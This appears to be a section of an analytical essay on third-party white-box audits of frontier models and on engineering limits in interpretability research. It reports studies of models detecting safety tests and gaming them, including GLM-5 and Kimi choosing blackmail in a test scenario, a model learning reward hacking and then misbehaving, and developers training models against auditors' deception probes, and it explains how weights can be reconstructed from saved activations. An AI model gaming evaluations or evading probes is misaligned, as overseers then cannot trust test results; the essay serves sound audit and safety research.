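Google DeepMind piloted a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing organisation, ran the tests, and that OpenMined's software managed the submission and approval of each side's code. The pilot covered benchmark answers but not activations.

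The think tank Pour Demain has tested the white-box part on an open model. It ran vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that encryption made these runs 33% slower. vLLM-Lens turns off CUDA graphs, so the CPU has to send extra instructions, and the enclave encrypts each one. The hooks themselves added little to the slowdown.

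The 33% figure compares vLLM-Lens with and without encryption, so it leaves out the slowdown from turning off CUDA graphs. In another set of timings from the same work, apparently for a smaller model, a job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary vLLM and 2.168 seconds with vLLM-Lens in an enclave, nearly five times as long. AISI's own benchmark found a much smaller slowdown for vLLM-Lens, probably because the benchmark processed many requests at once. Even a fivefold slowdown would add only about \$2,000 to the cost of the steering step, so speed is no reason to reject enclaves for an audit of this size.

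McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave software. They say attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but auditors need something to compare those weights with. If the production servers also run in enclaves, the auditor can check that the audit and production enclaves attest to the same fingerprint. Otherwise, attestation shows which file the auditor tested, but not whether customers are using the same one.

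*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard interface for reading internal signals and a controlled exit for results. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Until then, the most practical plan may be for auditors to explore on site, then run their final tests in an enclave with prompts the developer has never seen.

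### What activations reveal about the weights

Developers' most serious objection is that an auditor could steal the model or make it easier for someone else to steal. The weights are very expensive to train, and a leaked copy would have no safeguards. None of the four arrangements requires developers to hand over the weights, but an auditor could reconstruct parts of them from some internal values.

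Take a single weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. An auditor who saves both values for $d$ tokens can put them side by side as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. If the inputs are different enough from one another, then

$$Y = WX, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = YX^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the width of the input. For a width of 7,168, that many tokens are enough, or about the length of a long article. Rounding would make the result slightly inexact, and more tokens would reduce the error. The final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores for the vocabulary, is exposed in the same way to anyone who can save both the last activation and all the scores.

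Reading the residual stream at one layer is much safer. Attention and an MLP sit between two layers and are not linear, so the auditor can't simply solve for their weights. Someone with enough data could still train another model to imitate the layer. Even one vector reveals the model's width, which Anthropic withheld for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The developer can therefore decide value by value what to share. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests, since access to a few weights may be harmless while access to some activations is not. The simplest protection is to keep raw activations on the developer's servers and release only results. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. Probe scores for the 50 million tokens of the behavioural tests, at four bytes per token, take up 200 megabytes, which is too little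 to smuggle out the whole model. The 43 terabytes of SAE data are large enough to hide the weights in, so they would have to stay on the servers.

A limit on size doesn't protect secrets that fit on one page, such as a new attention design or the recipe for a training run. Developers have to rely on contracts and the people involved to protect those. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses and legal penalties protect clients. They add that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk, because competitors regularly recruit them.

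### Secret tests, private conversations and cost

Auditors also need to keep some information from the developer. A developer who knows the test prompts can train the model to do well on them, and one who has the auditor's deception probe could train the model until the probe no longer detects deception. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses this conflict between the auditor's needs and the developer's. Enclaves can hide the prompts, but the developer will want to inspect any code that accesses the weights. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by submitting general code for running a probe and keeping the probe's parameters private.

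User privacy creates a harder trade-off, because the most realistic test prompts are real conversations, and realism matters more if models can recognise artificial ones. Sharing activations instead of text wouldn't solve the problem, since they contain much of the same information, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can even describe them in words. For the sabotage experiment, Treutlein and colleagues used Anthropic's internal usage data. An outside auditor could also use internal transcripts from employees who consent, though a company's programmers don't use a model quite as its customers do. If a test needs customers' conversations, the developer could run the auditor's probes where the data are already stored and release only totals.

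A GPU bill of \$50,000 is tiny compared with the tens of millions of dollars that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* gives as the cost of training a leading model. Engineers' time is harder to spare, because the people who know the serving code are also the ones a company needs most in the weeks before a release, when an audit would be most useful.

Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to any that a developer's own safety team used, which would reduce this burden. Anthropic already has probes, SAEs and steering for its own models, so its engineers wouldn't have to build everything from scratch for an auditor. The rule would help less at a company that has never built such tools, and it could discourage the company from starting. Engineers there would have to get the first hook working inside their own serving code, then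 redo some of that work whenever the code or the model changed.

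## Does engineering explain which interpretability research gets done?

Most published interpretability research uses models much smaller than the best available. Anthropic has called engineering one of the field's major bottlenecks, and NNsight and vLLM-Lens give similar diagnoses. Engineering explains part of this pattern, though probably less than it did in 2024, and it is seldom the only obstacle.

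### A count of the models in 184 papers

For their paper on NNsight, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined which models interpretability researchers had studied. From the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field, they kept the 184 that had appeared since 2019 and included experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Guessing among the four options for each question gives a score of about 25%.

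Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models existed by then. In 2019–2020, the median openly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model used in the papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that a lack of capable open models couldn't be the whole explanation, and suggested that engineering barriers might be part of it.

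The count shows which models researchers chose but not why, so it doesn't test that suggestion. It leaves out papers that studied only closed models, such as Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Surveys also tend to cite older, well-known papers, which probably makes the field look more dated than it was.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. The 40% threshold would also mean less now, because many small open models score well above it. Recent papers still often study only models far smaller than the largest ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2026, covers ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open model announced the same year, has 40 times as many parameters as the largest of the ten.

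### The argument for better tools

The case for engineering as the main constraint goes roughly like this:

1. Large models have properties that small ones lack.
2. Few people can instrument large models.
3. Better tools would therefore change what researchers find.

The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone, because researchers also need a method that works once the hook is in place, enough time to interpret the results, and permission to use the model.

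The best-known evidence that large models differ from smaller ones comes from Read and colleagues (2026) at AISI. They looked for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming, where it behaves differently as a result. They found gaming in GLM-5, which has about 744 billion parameters, and awareness in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, but not in smaller models. In a scenario where the model can blackmail someone, Kimi voiced suspicion of a test in about a quarter of its runs, but it resorted to blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others.

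Other results suggest that size is less decisive. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, sometimes identified a safety test as a test and behaved more cautiously. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often 15 models treated a task as an evaluation in their written reasoning. For 11 models, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The four exceptions included Kimi K2.6, but also the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, which reached 5.6% and 5.5%.

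Large models also differ a lot from one another. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test and scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 at 39%. The models that Read and colleagues compared differ in training as well as size, so I think their finding is a good reason to study large models but doesn't prove that size causes evaluation gaming.

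The premise that few people can instrument large models was clearly true in 2024 but is less true now. GLM-5's weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison 2026, *GLM-5*), so holding them takes three servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, which cost about \$52,000 a month at \$3 per GPU-hour. But vLLM-Lens ran three probes on a compressed version of GLM-5 for less than \$6 of computing time. For methods that need only the residual stream, the software now exists, and the main obstacle is paying for the GPUs or sharing them.

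### What a small model can settle

Researchers can study many questions about mechanisms in a small model. It takes less compute to run, and they can build it so that they know the right answer in advance. The two-layer network used to expose the shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders is an extreme case.

Researchers can train in a behaviour that they would otherwise have to look for in a frontier model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, they trained a model to write Python type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it expects) during evaluations but not in deployment. They then added a steering vector during evaluations, and the model acted as if it were deployed. Because the researchers had chosen the deployment behaviour, they could check whether steering brought it out, whereas nobody has a known deployment behaviour to check against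 for GLM-5.

Participants in the European pilot of NDIF had access to a large model but mostly ran smaller ones, so a lack of access isn't always what keeps researchers from using large models.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. In the late layers of Gemma 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features matching a single neuron made up 57.9% of transcoder activity in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Part of this increase may come from the transcoders themselves, because their dictionaries stay the same size while larger models have more neurons.

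In their test on two-word phrases, the best neuron for a phrase in an ordinary model almost never responded specifically to that phrase. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, it did so for 20.1% of phrases. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 are also mixture-of-experts models, so someone who had studied only small ordinary models might dismiss their neurons too quickly. But Gemma 4 26B fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, so the researchers needed a mixture-of-experts model more than a huge one.

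### Good scores for a random network

Better infrastructure helps less if the methods it supports are unreliable. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious case because they account for most of the petabytes of data that laboratories have stored.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores can tell a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment went like this:

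1. They made several random versions of each model. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original.
2. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained and random models, using 100 million tokens for each SAE.
3. For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B read texts that activated the feature and wrote an explanation.
4. Llama then saw new texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were where the feature was active.

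For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

This is probably because a random network still passes information along. Every occurrence of "dog" starts with the same vector, and random layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to learn a "dog" feature. The explanation "responds to the word dog" is correct and scores well, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training.

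Another measurement did separate the two. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero for a feature that responds only to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the features become more abstract. In random models, it stayed low. So SAEs do find something different in trained models, but the standard scores mostly miss it.

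The problem would have been easy to overlook in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had found that the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues saw a gap between the two at 70 million parameters that narrowed as the models grew. This is some of the best evidence for studying larger models, although a model with 6.9 billion parameters was large enough to reveal the problem.

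Explained variance can mislead in a different way. In some models, a few activation values are so large that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The features that mattered most to the model's predictions were among the least stable. When the researchers retrained an SAE on GPT-2 from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the new SAE. In the five most affected models, an average of between 19 and 27 of 50 randomly chosen features had no match.

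Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards fixed much of the problem, which a larger harvest would not have done. In the affected models, this raised the share of important features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. The researchers worked out the fix with 5 million tokens of text, compared with 3 billion in Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking.

### The book on the shelf

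AISI's later work on GLM-5 shows how better access can expose a weak method. AISI repeated a test that Anthropic had used on Claude Opus 4.6. AISI computed a steering vector from the difference between activations on texts about evaluation and activations on texts about deployment, then used it to make GLM-5 less aware of being tested in the blackmail scenario.

For comparison, the team made vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about a book on the top shelf and one about a book on the bottom shelf. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary, the shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vector did. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it blackmailed no one and often said it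 was in a test. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real evaluation gaming, but wanted more evidence.

Open weights and a working steering tool made this discovery possible, which supports the argument for better tools. The remaining problem is how to design the comparison. One option is to use many unrelated vectors. If the evaluation vector were no different from $k$ others, the chance that it would have the largest effect is

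$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

so 19 unrelated vectors would bring that chance down to 5%. At the running costs estimated earlier for an audit, testing 19 vectors at three strengths, with 1,000 runs each, would take about 635 GPU-hours, or \$1,900. A large effect would still not prove that the vector works by changing the model's beliefs about being tested.

### Google DeepMind's turn to simpler methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority, after finding that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar settings. Later that year, it argued that researchers should start with a concrete safety task, try the simplest method first and judge a technique by whether it helps with the task. It didn't give up on SAEs altogether, and released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

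Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) also found that SAEs did not beat ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders and found that a model's own neurons did at least as well as each of them. SAEs and transcoders may still be more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, which DeepMind's classification tasks did not test.

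This change makes instrumentation and computing time more important than storage. Training a probe takes gigabytes of activations instead of petabytes, so a team that follows DeepMind's advice has less use for fast shuffles and huge disks. But running a probe on live traffic requires a reliable hook inside a production engine, and testing it on realistic tasks requires the model to generate long transcripts.

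### Hours of reading for a short prompt

Someone has to read a graph of features before it can explain a model. In March 2025 Anthropic said that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else seems to have published a comparable figure since. At three hours per prompt, one person would need about a year and a half to read the graphs for 1,000 short prompts. The scenarios in the audit described earlier run to 10,000 tokens each, hundreds of times as long as those prompts. Computing graphs is already easier than reading them. At two hours each, the first 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would take seven years of full-time work to study.

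Language models now do some of this reading. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a graph from Gemma 3 27B's neurons to study how the model comes to express distress, and had Claude Haiku pick out the candidate neurons related to apology or distress. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations directly in words, but they produce far more text than a person could read.

Automated reading saves people many hours but makes the quality of the explanations harder to judge. Llama's explanations of random networks were accurate but missed what mattered, and the AI investigator in *AuditBench* often had trouble telling useful clues from noise. A person who reads fewer graphs more carefully may notice such problems, so human time will probably still limit results that someone has to rely on, such as an auditor's conclusion that a model is safe.

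Better engineering can help here too. A researcher who can test a guess within seconds by suppressing a feature and rerunning the prompt wastes less time on wrong interpretations. If each test takes hours, they have to rely more on reading the graph.

### Models that no tool can open

NNsight, vLLM-Lens and DMI-Lib all need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them to study closed models, no matter how good their software is or how many GPUs they have.

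Engineering constraints affect which projects researchers choose. For example, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a guide to investigating models that misbehave, uses open frontier models throughout because they allow a wider range of methods than closed models' APIs.

Even a government institute can face the same limit. Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also showed misalignment in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, wanted to study why, but they had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. This left them unsure whether the finding holds for other models. They called that uncertainty "a blocker" and rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools.

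The rebuilt experiment only partly reproduced Anthropic's results. Models consistently learned to cheat, and some then behaved very badly in some tests, but Golechha and colleagues did not see high rates of misalignment across all the tests. The difference could come from the model, the training tasks or something that Anthropic didn't disclose, and they can't tell which without access to Claude.

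Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model's behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes testers who hid fake labels in tasks for GPT-5. The model refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer, but its reasoning text contained signs that it knew about the evaluation. The testers learned this without reading the model's activations, though they couldn't suppress the suspicion inside the model and see what changed.

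However, permission can't explain the gap in the 2024 count between the open models researchers studied and the larger open models they could have downloaded. Cost, engineering, and the habit of testing new methods on familiar small models are more plausible explanations. Permission matters most for research on the strongest models and for checking what their developers report about them.

### Coding agents as engineers

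If a shortage of engineers is part of the problem, AI coding agents might solve it. The evidence so far is mixed. Agents were able to add hooks to vLLM-Lens but struggled with vLLM's internals. NNsight's guide for coding agents suggests that its developers expect agents to write experiments with it.

The dangerous mistakes are the ones that cause no error message, such as saving an MLP's output instead of the full residual stream. Researchers can catch many of these by comparing the engine with a slower program they trust. They run the same text through both and calculate, for each token,

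$$e = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{engine}} - h_{\text{reference}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{reference}} \rVert}.$$

Rounding alone should make $e$ small, perhaps one percent. If the hook saved only the MLP's output, $e$ will usually be close to 1, because that output is a small part of the residual stream. A hook that assigns vectors to the wrong tokens will also fail this check.

This check suits agents because they can keep changing the code until it passes. Running it on a small model from the same family will catch most mistakes, and splitting that model over two GPUs will catch some that appear only with tensor parallelism. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and writing a hook with a test like this is a well-specified task. Choosing where to put the hook, or which comparison would make a steering result convincing, is much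 harder to specify.

It is hard to say how much engineering time agents save on interpretability infrastructure, because nobody seems to have published a comparison. In 2026 Anthropic was still advertising for interpretability engineers and describing infrastructure as a bottleneck, although its staff have access to some of the best coding models. The advertisements are weak evidence that agents had not made these engineers unnecessary.

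Agents could be especially useful where a developer has few engineers to spare. A company could have an agent write and test the hooks for an outside audit inside its private serving code, and ask an engineer only to review them. White-box access would then take less of the engineers' time, and the company wouldn't have to show the auditor its code.

Agents also create more demand for infrastructure, because they can run experiments much faster than people. An agent that submits 10,000 two-second patching jobs to a server that handles one request at a time would occupy it for five and a half hours.
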